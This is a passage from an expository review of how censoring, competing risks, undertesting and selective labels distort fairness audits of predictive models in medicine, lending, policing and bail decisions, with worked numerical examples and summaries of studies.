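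Overall concordance is an average of these figures, weighted by the number of comparable pairs of each kind. If one group rarely has the event first, the model can do badly on those pairs and still have a good overall score. The paper gives results from three sources of health data:

| Model, with groups a and b | Both in a | Both in b | a first, b later | b first, a later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
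| Death, Cox model (men, women) | 59.8% | 66.8% | 80.5% | 42.6% |
| Death, Cox model without sex (men, women) | 60.1% | 66.9% | 64.1% | 62.8% |
| Stroke, Cox model (Black, white) | 71.8% | 75.4% | 83.5% | 62.2% |
| Cardiovascular disease, PREVENT (men, women) | 74.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% | 75.5% |

The first two rows come from 7,874 older residents of a county in Minnesota. When a man died before a woman, the Cox model had usually given him the higher risk, but when a woman died before a man, it had given her the higher risk only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Concordance among men and among women differs by seven points, so concordance imparity would be about three or four points and would barely reflect this problem.

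Removing sex from the model nearly closed the 38-point gap between the two directions. The researchers then altered two blood measurements for every woman, so that the measurements partly revealed a patient's sex. With sex still excluded from the model, the gap rose again to 31 points.

The stroke data combine three long-running American studies, and the PREVENT results come from about 20,000 patients in an electronic health record database. PREVENT ranks women against other women more accurately than it ranks men against other men. But in pairs of one woman and one man, it gives the higher score to the person who has the event first less often when that person is the woman. If a clinic offered preventive care in order of predicted risk, some women would wait behind men who needed it less urgently.

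However, a gap between the two directions does not prove that the predictions are wrong. Suppose that men have a risk of 30% and women 20%, and nothing else about a person helps to predict the event. A perfectly calibrated model then gives every man a higher score than every woman. It correctly ranks all the pairs in which the man has the event first and none of those in which the woman does. Raising one group's scores always improves one direction and worsens the other, so an evaluator who wants equal figures may have to accept worse calibration. According to the paper, the order matters most when people compete for something scarce, such as places on a waiting list. It matters less when a clinic treats everyone above a fixed risk.

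### Which measures detect added bias

In an early experiment, Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, compared ranking with other ways of measuring fairness on censored data. They took 29 published datasets and damaged the data for one group, either by shuffling the features of a growing share of its members, from 0% to 90%, or by removing more and more members. Each time, they trained a random survival forest and checked whether the gap between groups grew on each of eight measures.

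Both versions of concordance in the study detected both kinds of damage, the removal of members and the shuffling of features. Shuffling widened the fitted gap from about 2 points to 14 in ordinary concordance, and from about 3 to 14 in the version with censoring weights. Two weighted measures of prediction error, the Brier score and the log loss, also detected both kinds of damage in both versions. Two likelihood-based measures responded to the removal of members but hardly at all to shuffling. The calibration measure that compares predicted and actual event counts detected both kinds of damage, but the other calibration measure gave no clear result.

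The similar results for weighted and unweighted concordance don't show that weights hardly matter, because Sonabend and colleagues added errors that had nothing to do with follow-up. Their experiment tests whether a measure detects a model that really is worse for one group, not whether unequal censoring creates a false gap, which is the main danger in dropping records.

### Later measures and audits

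Some newer measures use censoring status in a way that reveals little about accuracy. Hu and Chen evaluate their models partly with two measures by Rahman and Purushotham. Both measures pair each censored person with people whose event came at the same time or later. The score gets worse when the two people in a pair have similar features but different predicted chances of being event-free. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone therefore gets a perfect score of zero, however wrong it is. The group version adds up such pairs within each group without comparing groups, so it can't detect whether a model works worse for Black patients than for white ones.

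*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) applied concordance to 418,968 patients who had surgery for prostate cancer. Among pairs of patients from different groups, the standard model's concordance was 69.9% for pairs that included a white patient and 67.8% for pairs that included a Black patient. Training the model to protect the worst-served group raised the latter figure to 69.6%. These figures combine both directions of comparison, so they do not show which group the model tends to rank first.

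Do and colleagues calculated concordance without weights, although their patients were diagnosed between 2004 and 2021 and so could be followed for very different lengths of time. They also excluded patients with "incomplete follow-up data". This probably means patients with no usable follow-up record, since the models use censored times, but excluding them could still skew the comparison if they were more common in one group.

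The calibration results are much more worrying than the two-point gap in concordance. By the study's index, the standard model's predicted survival probabilities were off by an average of 52 percentage points for Black patients and 43 for white patients. Among the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients died sooner than the others, so the model underestimated their risk. The retrained model reduced the average error for Black patients to 30 points. An evaluator who looked only at concordance would have missed most of the problem and most of the improvement.

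Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, examines why survival differs between groups. His method estimates each person's chance of survival over time, under stated assumptions about censoring and confounding. It then divides the difference between groups into a direct effect of group membership, indirect effects through other variables, and non-causal associations. He uses it to trace how racial disparities develop after patients enter intensive care.

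## Patients who die of something else, leave care or are never tested

Censoring weights and weighted concordance work only if people who leave observation have the same prospects as similar people who stay. This assumption often fails in medicine. A patient may stop attending appointments because she is getting worse, die of a different disease, or never have the test that would reveal her illness.

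Suppose a model predicts which heart patients will need an emergency admission within two years. Groups C and D have 1,000 patients each, and the model flags 300 in each group. In each group, 150 of the flagged patients are getting worse in a way that no recorded variable shows, and 120 of them will need an emergency admission. So will 60 of the other 150 flagged patients and 70 of the 700 unflagged patients.

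Everyone in C stays under observation. In D, 100 of the 150 worsening patients leave, perhaps to live with relatives in another town, in the first month, before anyone has an emergency admission. The evaluator then sees 200 flagged patients in D, 100 of whom have an emergency admission. Since 200 of the 300 flagged patients stayed, each patient who stayed gets a weight of 1.5.

| Measure | True value in C and D | D, censored records dropped | D, weighted |
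|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| TPR | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Weighting improves the TPR estimate, pushes the FPR estimate past its true value and does not improve the PPV estimate. The weights let the 200 patients who stayed stand in for the 100 who left, but the patients who left were sicker. If the records included whether each patient was getting worse, adding that variable to the censoring model would bring the PPV estimate back to 60%.

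Dropping censored records usually leaves too many people with the event in the sample. In D it leaves too few, because the people most likely to have the event left first. If healthy patients had left instead because they felt well, PPV in D would have been too high. An evaluator therefore can't predict the direction of the false gap without knowing who leaves each group and why.

### Deaths from other causes

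A patient who dies of cancer can no longer have a heart attack, yet many analysts record him as censored on the day he died, as if he could still have one later. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, cite a review of 50 medical studies that found competing events in 70% of them. More than half of those studies did not handle them adequately.

Suppose a study compares 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients. In the first five years, 100 of the younger patients and 400 of the older ones die of other causes, and nobody has a heart attack. In the next five years, 20% of the survivors in each group have a heart attack. These are 180 younger patients and 120 older ones, so the ten-year risks are 18% and 12%.

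If the evaluator treats the deaths as censoring, the Kaplan–Meier method gives 20% in both groups. Dropping the patients who died also gives 20%. Counting them as free of heart attacks gives the correct 18% and 12%, because they died without having one. Counting people who leave a study this way mislabels them, but it is right for people who die of something else if the question is how many patients will actually have a heart attack.

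Real studies also lose patients for ordinary reasons, so the evaluator needs a method that handles both. The usual one estimates the cumulative incidence, which is the probability of having the event of interest by time t without a competing event coming first:

F(t) = Σ S(just before tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ, added over all event times tᵢ up to t.

Here dᵢ is the number of people who have a heart attack at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still under observation with neither event. S is the estimated chance of having had neither event so far. For the older patients, S is 60% after five years, so their estimated risk of a heart attack is 60% × 20% = 12%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high because it applies the 20% to everyone, including the 40% who have died.

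The 20% figure can be read as the risk of a heart attack if nobody died of anything else. Even then, it is correct only if the patients who died would have had the same risk of a heart attack as the survivors, which is doubtful when smoking causes both cancer and heart disease.

An evaluator who treats other deaths as censoring will overstate the observed risk in every group, and most in the group with the most other deaths. A model that correctly predicts 18% for younger patients and 12% for older ones will seem to underestimate their risk by 2 and 8 points, respectively. A model that wrongly predicts 20% for everyone will seem perfectly calibrated. Developers who treat other deaths as censoring in training tend to produce the second kind of model, so an evaluator who makes the same mistake will miss the error.

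Jeanselme and colleagues show that the relative overestimate equals the share of people whose competing event comes first, among those who would have had the event by time t if nothing else had intervened. This share is 40% for the older patients (the difference between 20% and 12%, divided by 20%) and 10% for the younger patients. The formula is exact for the Kaplan–Meier method only if the two events are independent given a patient's features, but the method overestimates cumulative incidence either way.

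Four types of model were fitted to 25 simulated datasets of 30,000 people, each with and without the competing event. The errors followed the formula closely at the longest horizon, and neural networks had the same error as a standard regression.

They also tested the models on 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of cardiovascular disease. By the end of follow-up, 26% of those who joined at 50 or over had died of something else, compared with 11% of younger participants. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. When their best model accounted for these deaths, its one-year score for the older group improved by 0.022, and the gap between the age groups narrowed by 0.017. At ten years, both changes were 0.001, smaller than the variation between test samples.

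These results fit the theory poorly. The error from ignoring other deaths should grow as those deaths accumulate, and in the study they made up about 6% of the events seen in the first year and 31% of those seen within ten years. But the improvement was largest when other deaths were rarest, so something else about how the models were fitted probably explains much of it.

The effect on treatment is easier to believe. American guidelines recommend considering statins at a ten-year risk of 10%. Among participants over 40, accounting for deaths from other causes would have spared 1.8% unnecessary treatment, but left 0.2% untreated who later developed cardiovascular disease. This unnecessary treatment was 3.5 times as common among men as among women, possibly because men's cardiovascular risk was nearly twice as high, which may have put more of them near the threshold. Men were only slightly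 more likely to die of other causes (19% against 17%). The real-data results cover only age and sex, so the evidence that ignoring other deaths distorts comparisons by race or income is still theoretical.

To correct for deaths from other causes, an evaluator needs the date and cause of each death, usually from a national death register. Without a link to that register, a hospital can't tell a patient who died at home from one who moved away.

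### Patients who leave care

Analysts often put these patients in one category. *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues, 2026) compares models by sex, race and education, using an American database of about 55,000 patients. It treats everyone without a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as censored at the last visit. This groups together participants who were well when the data ended, those who died, and those who had become too confused to attend and so very likely had the disease.

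Loss to follow-up can differ substantially between groups, as it did between Black men and other men in the heart studies that Foryciarz and colleagues pooled. There is less evidence on how such differences affect a fairness measure. The closest study examines a related problem, care that patients receive outside the hospitals that supplied the records.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, linked hospital records, mainly from Florida, to insurance claims, which show visits that the hospital records miss. They called a patient's record high-continuity if it captured at least 20% of the visits in the claims, averaging outpatient and inpatient care. Among 24,043 patients with type 2 diabetes, 35% of Black patients, 39% of Hispanic patients and 20% of white patients had high-continuity records. The figure was 40% for people on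 Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and 11% for people on Medicare, which mainly covers older people.

This is the reverse of what Huang and colleagues expected, since minority patients often have worse access to care. They suggest the network's access to Medicaid data may explain the result. Insurance seems to account for part of the difference, since the gap between Black and white patients is 15 points overall but 9 within Medicaid and 4 within Medicare.

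They then trained models to predict diabetes and tested them on different sets of patients. The false positive rates were:

| Trained on | Tested on | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-continuity records | High-continuity records | 3.1% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| High-continuity records | Everyone | 20.5% | 34.1% | 50.6% |
| Everyone | High-continuity records | 5.6% | 14.4% | 18.1% |
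| Everyone | Everyone | 7.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% |

The first model's gap between Black and white patients is about 5 points when it is tested only on patients with good records, and about 14 when it is tested on all patients. Changing the test group has a much weaker effect on the model trained on everyone. Its gap between Black and white patients grows from 9 points to 11 when the test includes everyone, while its gap between Hispanic and white patients shrinks from 13 to 10.

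The results also depend on how diabetes is defined. When Huang and colleagues required a high blood sugar result as well as a diagnosis, the model trained on high-continuity records had its highest false positive rate among white patients, on both test sets. The manuscript still has placeholders where its study dates should be. The study is reasonable evidence that filtering out poor records can change a gap between groups, but it doesn't show how much, or in which direction, loss to follow-up would change one.

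The most direct remedy is to trace some of the missing patients. In group D, 100 flagged patients left care. Suppose the evaluator picks 20 of them at random, traces them through relatives or other hospitals, and learns that 16 had an emergency admission. Each traced patient represents five who left, so about 80 of the 100 had one. Adding the 100 events among the patients who stayed gives 180 out of 300, the correct PPV of 60%. The sample has to be random, and the evaluator has to find nearly everyone in it. If the evaluator finds only the ten who are easiest to trace, and they are also the healthiest, the estimated PPV will be too low again.

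### What the data can identify

Without such extra data, the evaluator has to assume something about the people who left. Plečko sets out what survival data can establish under different kinds of censoring. If censoring is not informative, the data determine each group's survival curve. With competing events, they determine the cumulative incidence of each event, but not how the event times are related, because only the first event is observed. They therefore can't determine how often one event would happen if the other did not exist. Under informative censoring, no amount of data can determine even the survival curve for the event of interest.

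His way round this is to assume a strength for the connection between leaving and having the event, then repeat the analysis with other strengths. The connection is measured by Kendall's τ. At τ = 0, the time when someone leaves says nothing about when the event would have happened. At higher values, people who would have the event early also tend to leave early. A formula called a copula then ties the two together:

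P(event after t and censoring after c) = C(S(t), G(c)),

where S(t) is the chance of no event by t, G(c) is the chance of no censoring by c, and τ sets the shape of C. The data show how many people have the event first and how many leave first at each stage. For a chosen τ, the analyst works forward from the start and finds the values of S and G that would produce those numbers.

In group D, the same idea amounts to choosing an event rate for the 100 flagged patients who left. If it was 50%, as for those who stayed, PPV is 50%. If it was 80%, PPV is 60%. The data fit both assumptions equally well, so a doctor's knowledge of why patients leave is worth more here than a larger sample. (An evaluator can also calculate the most extreme values that the missing outcomes allow.)

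Plečko applied the framework to 249,958 patients admitted to Australian intensive care units, 10,436 of them Indigenous. He had death records from the National Death Index as well as from the hospitals, so he could count patients who died months after going home. The remaining censoring came from the date the data ended, and he could reasonably treat it as non-informative.

Indigenous patients had lower survival in the first weeks, but after 80 days the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. The overall difference was small because larger effects offset each other. Worse health on admission lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points after 50 days, a large effect when fewer than 10% of all patients died, while their younger age and other factors raised it.

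Readmission to intensive care was a harder problem, because frail patients are more likely both to die and to need readmission. Plečko wanted to know how the groups would compare if death did not prevent readmission, so he used τ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The estimates suggested more readmissions among Indigenous patients, but were too uncertain to show how many more. Varying τ doesn't test the choice of copula, which is a separate assumption. The study also compares patients' outcomes rather than evaluating a predictive model, so it doesn't show how much informative censoring would change a gap in TPR or PPV.

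### Patients who are never tested

A patient who stays in care can still have an unknown outcome if nobody orders the test. Hospital datasets often record untested patients as healthy. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups. They use "undertesting" only when the rates differ between patients with the same risk, because a group with less disease may need fewer tests.

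They compared testing rates in 417,923 admissions of Black and white patients to a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to have seven of the nine tests examined:

| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Basic blood chemistry | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
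| Chest X-ray | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The other two significant differences were in a more detailed blood count and a test for heart failure. Blood cultures are especially important because common definitions of sepsis depend on them, so a patient who never has one can't count as a case. But the comparison doesn't adjust for how ill the patients were, so it establishes disparate censorship but doesn't show that any group was undertested.

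Testing might differ among equally sick patients for several reasons. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022), Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues describe patients whose insurance or distance from a hospital limits their access to tests, and guidelines based on the symptoms of a different group. Doctors may also order a test mainly when they expect an abnormal result. In another set of intensive care records, the researchers found fewer test orders for women, Black patients and people with public insurance. Their experiments concern missing inputs to a model, not missing outcomes.

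### Dropping untested patients or counting them as healthy

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same disease rate, and a model works equally well in both. It flags 200 patients in each group, 100 of whom have the disease, and misses 40 cases among the other 800. In the well-tested group, doctors test 90% of flagged and 50% of unflagged patients. In the undertested group, they test 60% of flagged and 20% of unflagged patients. For now, assume that among patients with the same flag status, testing is unrelated to disease.

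| Measure | True value in both groups | Untested dropped, well-tested / undertested | Untested counted as healthy, well-tested / undertested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease rate | 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
| TPR | 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| FPR | 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| PPV | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.30 |

With both methods, the model seems to catch a larger share of cases in the undertested group. Doctors rarely test unflagged patients in that group, so they seldom discover the cases that the model missed. An evaluator looking for harm to the group would conclude that the model serves it better. This false gap appears because doctors concentrate their tests on flagged patients more heavily in the undertested group. If they tested that group at exactly half the other group's rates, for flagged and unflagged patients alike, both groups would have a measured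 TPR of 82%.

The measured PPV depends on how untested patients are handled. Dropping them gives the correct PPV here, but counting them as healthy turns every correct warning that nobody checked into a false alarm. The undertested group has more unchecked warnings, so the model's warnings appear 15 points less reliable for that group.

Dropping untested patients no longer gives the right PPV if doctors can pick out sick patients by signs that aren't in the records. Suppose that in the undertested group, doctors test 80 of the 100 flagged patients with the disease and 40 of the 100 without it, which is still 60% overall. Dropping the untested gives a PPV of 67%, and counting them as healthy gives 40%. The well-tested group's figures are still 50% and 45%. So the two methods give false gaps in opposite directions, as they did for groups A and B.

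### Training on tests that doctors chose to order

Chang and colleagues studied models trained on such data. They proved that undertesting one group creates no gap in ranking accuracy if the groups have the same features and the same relation between features and disease, because the model then has no way to treat them differently.

If one group has more high-risk patients, undertesting that group can create a gap, while undertesting the lower-risk group leaves none in the long run. Both results depend on fairly strict assumptions, including that the features fully separate sick from healthy patients. A gap can also arise if the same symptoms mean different things in each group, as with heart attacks in women and men, and doctors don't account for those differences when deciding whom to test.

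In simulations, models trained on the recorded labels were evaluated on the true ones. With complete testing, the AUC was 98.3% in the lower-risk group and 99.0% in the higher-risk group. When the higher-risk group was severely undertested, the AUC fell to 85.0% in the lower-risk group and 90.0% in the higher-risk group, so the gap grew from 0.7 points to 5.0. The lower-risk group did worse even though it was fully tested, presumably because the model learned one rule for everyone from the bad labels. When the lower-risk group was undertested instead, the gap reached only 1.0 point.

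The AUC gap between groups can also understate the problem. Chang and colleagues measured how often the model ranks a sick patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other, then swapped the groups. Severe undertesting of the higher-risk group widened the difference between the two rates from 3.9 points to 16.6.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, a follow-up from the same research group, compares the two simple ways of handling untested patients in training. In its main simulation, doctors test a quarter of patients, and they test the group with less disease twice as often. Across different patterns of disease, models that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of 0.66, against 0.82 for models trained only on tested patients. But training only on tested patients was less dependable, with an AUC of 0.62 in the worst case.

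The paper proposes a method that uses both tested and untested patients. It first estimates, once, each patient's chance of being tested, and trains a model on the tested patients. It then alternates between two steps until the results stabilize: estimating the untested patients' risk with the model, and retraining the model on those estimates and the known outcomes. A penalty in the retraining lowers the estimated risk of untested patients, most strongly where doctors usually test similar people. The method gave a median AUC of 0.79 and a worst case of 0.77. The largest gap between groups, measured as the area between their ROC curves, was 0.06, compared with 0.08 when training on tested patients only.

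Weighting tested patients by their chance of being tested would be simpler, but it fails when doctors follow strict rules, such as never ordering a blood culture without a fever. The new method also can't learn much about patients whom doctors never test, and it assumes that the recorded features include everything that affects both the decision to test and the disease.

The paper's second experiment uses records of 5,301 Black and white patients, some with sepsis and some without. About 90% of them had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and then hid some outcomes using made-up testing rules. The new method's median AUC was 0.62, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on every outcome. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between the races than the new method, but one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

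Both papers simulate the testing decisions, so the effect of real undertesting on a fairness gap remains unmeasured. They also check models against true outcomes, which a hospital evaluator doesn't have.

Testing a random sample of the untested patients would supply those outcomes. The undertested group, in the case where testing is unrelated to disease among patients with the same flag, has 80 flagged and 640 unflagged patients without a test. If the hospital tests a random one in eight, or 10 flagged and 80 unflagged patients, it should find about 5 and 4 cases respectively. Multiplying by eight gives 40 and 32. Adding the 60 and 8 cases that doctors had already found gives 100 flagged and 40 unflagged cases, so the TPR is 71%, which is the correct value. The estimate is fragile because finding three or five unflagged cases would move the TPR to 76% or 68%. The hospital could make it more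 precise by testing a larger share of unflagged patients, since they account for all the cases that the model missed.

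## Outcomes hidden by the decision to detain, stop, lend or investigate

Researchers call an outcome a selective label when a decision determines whether anyone observes it. Some of these decisions prevent the outcome from happening. A defendant detained before trial can't miss a court date, so this outcome exists only for released defendants. Similarly, nobody can default on a loan that the bank refused. In other cases, the outcome exists but goes unseen, such as whether an untested patient has a disease or whether a person the police never stopped was carrying a weapon.

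Selective labels differ from outcomes that are missing because follow-up ran out. The man with 14 clean months gives an evaluator 14 months of information, and his two-year outcome will be known after ten more. A defendant who spent the whole case in jail never had the chance to miss court, so the Kaplan–Meier method has no months at risk to count for him, and longer follow-up won't add any. Choosing people by entry date doesn't help either, since judges detain people on every date.

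The reason the outcome is missing also causes more trouble. A study's closing date has nothing to do with anyone's risk, but a judge detains a defendant because she expects misconduct. If she relies on something that isn't in the records, such as how he behaved at the hearing, the missing outcomes differ from those of released defendants with the same recorded features. Court data may also show no misconduct for detained defendants, so an evaluator who uses the data uncorrected will count them all as safe.

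### A model that is fair only to the people it can see

A developer can adjust a model until its error rates are equal across groups, but often has outcomes only for people whom earlier decision-makers selected. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, work out what happens when somebody applies the adjusted model to everyone. Their main measure, the inequity of opportunity, concerns people who deserve a favourable decision. In lending, for groups E and F, it is

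ε = P(approved, given creditworthy and in E) − P(approved, given creditworthy and in F).

A positive value means that the model treats creditworthy people in F worse.

Suppose groups E and F each have 200 creditworthy applicants, 100 with strong credit files and 100 with weak ones. A bank lent to everyone with a strong file, but to only 50 of the people with weak files in E and 20 of those in F. The bank therefore knows of 150 good borrowers in E and 120 in F.

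A new model approves only strong files. Its true approval rate among creditworthy people is 50% in both groups, so it is fair by this measure. But the developer sees approval rates of 100/150 = 67% in E and 100/120 = 83% in F, and concludes that the model favours F. To equalise the rates, the developer raises the cut-off for F until the model rejects 20 of F's strong files. The observed rate in F falls to 80/120 = 67%, matching E, but the true rate falls to 40%, ten points below E's.

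Kallus and Zhou give a general formula for this residual gap. Let Δ be the approval rate among all creditworthy people in a group, minus the rate among those whose outcomes are known. Then

ε in the full population = Δ for E − Δ for F.

The proof is that both groups have the same observed approval rate after the adjustment, which cancels out when one group's true rate is subtracted from the other's. In the example, Δ is 50 − 67 = −17 points for E and 40 − 67 = −27 points for F, a difference of ten points. If selection distorted both groups equally, there would be no residual gap.

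### Which group the residual gap harms

In the example, the adjustment harms the group that the bank had already screened more harshly. Kallus and Zhou prove that this must happen under certain conditions, a result they summarise as "bias in, bias out".

A bank screens a group harshly when it lends only to the group's safest applicants, while the police do so when they stop even members who look harmless. In both cases, the creditworthy or innocent people in the data look better, compared with their group as a whole, than they would under lenient screening. A developer who relies on this data will set too demanding a cut-off for the group.

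The result is guaranteed if selection shifts the two groups' scores in opposite directions. Suppose that in group E the creditworthy borrowers in the data have lower scores than creditworthy people generally, while in group F they have higher scores. Then no model that equalises the observed rates can favour F, and at least one such model will disadvantage it.

This situation should be uncommon, because a bank that wants to be repaid will prefer high scores in every group. When selection distorts both groups in the same direction, the outcome depends on which distortion is larger at the model's cut-offs. Group F is sure to lose if Δ is lower for F than for E at every pair of cut-offs in the relevant range. When E has higher scores overall, this condition only needs to hold for pairs where E's cut-off is at least as high as F's.

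Kallus and Zhou illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants in two equal groups. The disadvantaged group has fewer bank accounts and more late payments on average. The bank approves each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, so it isn't prejudiced in the ordinary sense. Equalising approval rates among past borrowers still sets the disadvantaged group's cut-off too high, however strict the other group's cut-off is. Any model whose observed approval rate among people who repay is between 58% and 95% disadvantages that group.

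Selection does not bias measured error rates if the chance of entering the data depends only on a person's group. The people in the data are then a random sample of each group, and every Δ is zero. For example, a bank that lent to a random 80% of one group and a random 40% of another would be discriminating, but a developer could still measure error rates correctly from its loans. The bias comes from selection within groups, for instance by income or neighbourhood.

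The residual gap can also harm a group that evaluators did not expect to be disadvantaged. Kallus and Zhou split a dataset of credit card holders at the median age, about 32. When they hid the tenth of people with the lowest incomes, the adjusted models disadvantaged younger people over a wide range of cut-offs. The models disadvantaged older people when the hidden tenth was those with the lowest income per dependant. The people and the predictive task were the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know how selection worked as well as which group has historically fared worse.

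### Stop-and-frisk in New York

New York's stop-and-frisk programme let police stop and sometimes search people on reasonable suspicion. Officers stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and around 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. The data contain a report on every stop but nothing about the people officers did not stop.

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find a weapon. They imagined the police using it to choose whom to stop. They then made two adjusted versions, one that equalises the share of innocent people flagged across racial groups and another that also equalises the share of weapon carriers missed.

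To estimate how these models would perform in the city as a whole, they weighted each stop by race and police precinct. The weight is the share of New Yorkers who belong to that race and live in that precinct, divided by the corresponding share of stops. If a group in one precinct makes up 1% of the city's population but 4% of stops, each of its stops gets a weight of 0.25. They capped the weights at 10.

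The table gives the share of innocent people whom each model flags:

| Group | One rate equalised, stops / city | Both rates equalised, stops / city |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11% / 14% | 14% / 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% / 15% | 14% / 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% / 20% | 14% / 22% |
| Other | 11% / 16% | 14% / 17% |
| White | 11% / 11% | 14% / 15% |

Both models treat the groups equally on the recorded stops. In the weighted population, the first model flags innocent white Hispanic people almost twice as often as innocent white people. The second has smaller gaps among innocent people, but it misses 22% of white weapon carriers, compared with 12% of white Hispanic carriers.

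These city figures rest on the strong assumption that, within each race and precinct, the people police stopped are typical residents. The model's inputs include 30 recorded reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement", which officers note only for people they stop. Most residents on most days give officers no such reason. The study shows that the models' equality disappears once the mix of races and precincts changes, which is enough to make an audit of recorded stops unreliable. The 20% figure for white Hispanic New Yorkers is much less certain than this finding.

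### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can learn about hidden outcomes in bail courts even when judges act on information missing from the records. Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and some courts assign defendants to judges almost at random.

Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. One releases 90 and the other releases 70. An evaluator can take the lenient judge's 90, treat the 20 with the highest predicted risk under a model as detained, and compare misconduct among the remaining 70 with misconduct among the strict judge's 70. Every outcome in this comparison is known. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) use differences between judges in a similar way. According to *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie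 and Hull, 2024), the 2018 study found that an algorithm could be more accurate than the judges and also reduce racial disparities.

The comparison can't show what would have happened to the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained, but a true or false positive rate for all defendants has to include them.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses extrapolation to account for defendants whom judges detain. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 28%, 30% and 32% among those they release, a straight line suggests a rate of 34% for a judge who released everyone. This would be the rate for all defendants, including those whom real judges detain.

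The researchers applied the idea to 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 268 judges released 73% of defendants. They counted missing court or being arrested for a new crime as misconduct. They tested an algorithm made up of decision trees, which they trained on released defendants without using race. It recommended release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

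Their measure of discrimination is the gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released:

gap = (1 − μ) × (white − Black release rate among people who would commit no misconduct) + μ × (white − Black release rate among people who would),

where μ is the misconduct rate if everyone were released. Only four numbers in this formula depend on hidden outcomes. For each race, they are the share of defendants who would commit misconduct, and the share who would do so *and* whom the algorithm would release. The researchers estimated each one by fitting a curve through the judges' results and extending it to a release rate of 100%.

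| Estimate for all defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would commit none, the published figures imply release rates of roughly 85% for white defendants and 83% for Black defendants, a gap that Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Most of the measured discrimination therefore comes from the algorithm's higher release rate for white defendants who would commit misconduct. An evaluator who looked only at people wrongly recommended for detention could easily miss this discrimination.

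Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the corrected gap is 7.9 percentage points. The same calculation on released defendants alone gives about 6.7, which is 1.2 points lower. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that selective labels cause little bias in this setting. An evaluator who dropped the detained defendants would have reached the right conclusion but underestimated the gap by about 15%.

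Event rates were distorted more. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the same cases and reports that released Black defendants had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than released white defendants. The corrected gap is 9.0 points, so the figure for released defendants is more than a quarter too small.

The 2024 study by Arnold and colleagues supports the same conclusion for training. They refitted a simple risk score, based on 12 features of the defendant and the charge, with corrections for the missing outcomes. Its average squared error fell by about 12.5%, but the 2.5-point racial gap in predicted risk between defendants with the same potential for misconduct barely changed.

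These reassuring results may not hold in other settings, because New York judges released nearly three quarters of defendants, so most outcomes were visible. A bank that refuses most applicants, or a hotline that ignores most calls, has much less information about the people it turned away.

### Whether judges are assigned at random

The extrapolation works only if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If lenient judges tended to get safer ones, misconduct would look too low at high release rates, and the fitted curve would underestimate the risk of defendants as a whole. If this happened more for one race, the estimated racial gap would be wrong too.

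New York's procedures make such sorting difficult. Arnold and colleagues explain that a rotating calendar assigns judges to day and night shifts in each county courthouse. Defendants usually appear soon after arrest, and a coordinator spreads cases across the open courtrooms. Police officers and lawyers would therefore struggle to predict which judge would hear a case. But judges can request particular days or shifts, so the researchers compare only judges who worked in the same courtroom and on the same shift and weekday within a given month.

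They then checked whether recorded features of defendants and their cases predicted how lenient the judge was. Most associations were small, and joint tests did not reject random assignment for white defendants (p = 0.300) or Black defendants (p = 0.101).

The second figure only just clears the loosest conventional threshold of 0.10. But a test with hundreds of thousands of cases can detect very small imbalances, so a borderline result doesn't suggest a large imbalance. No such test can rule out sorting on features that the court didn't record. The scheduling rules are better evidence on that point than the p-values.

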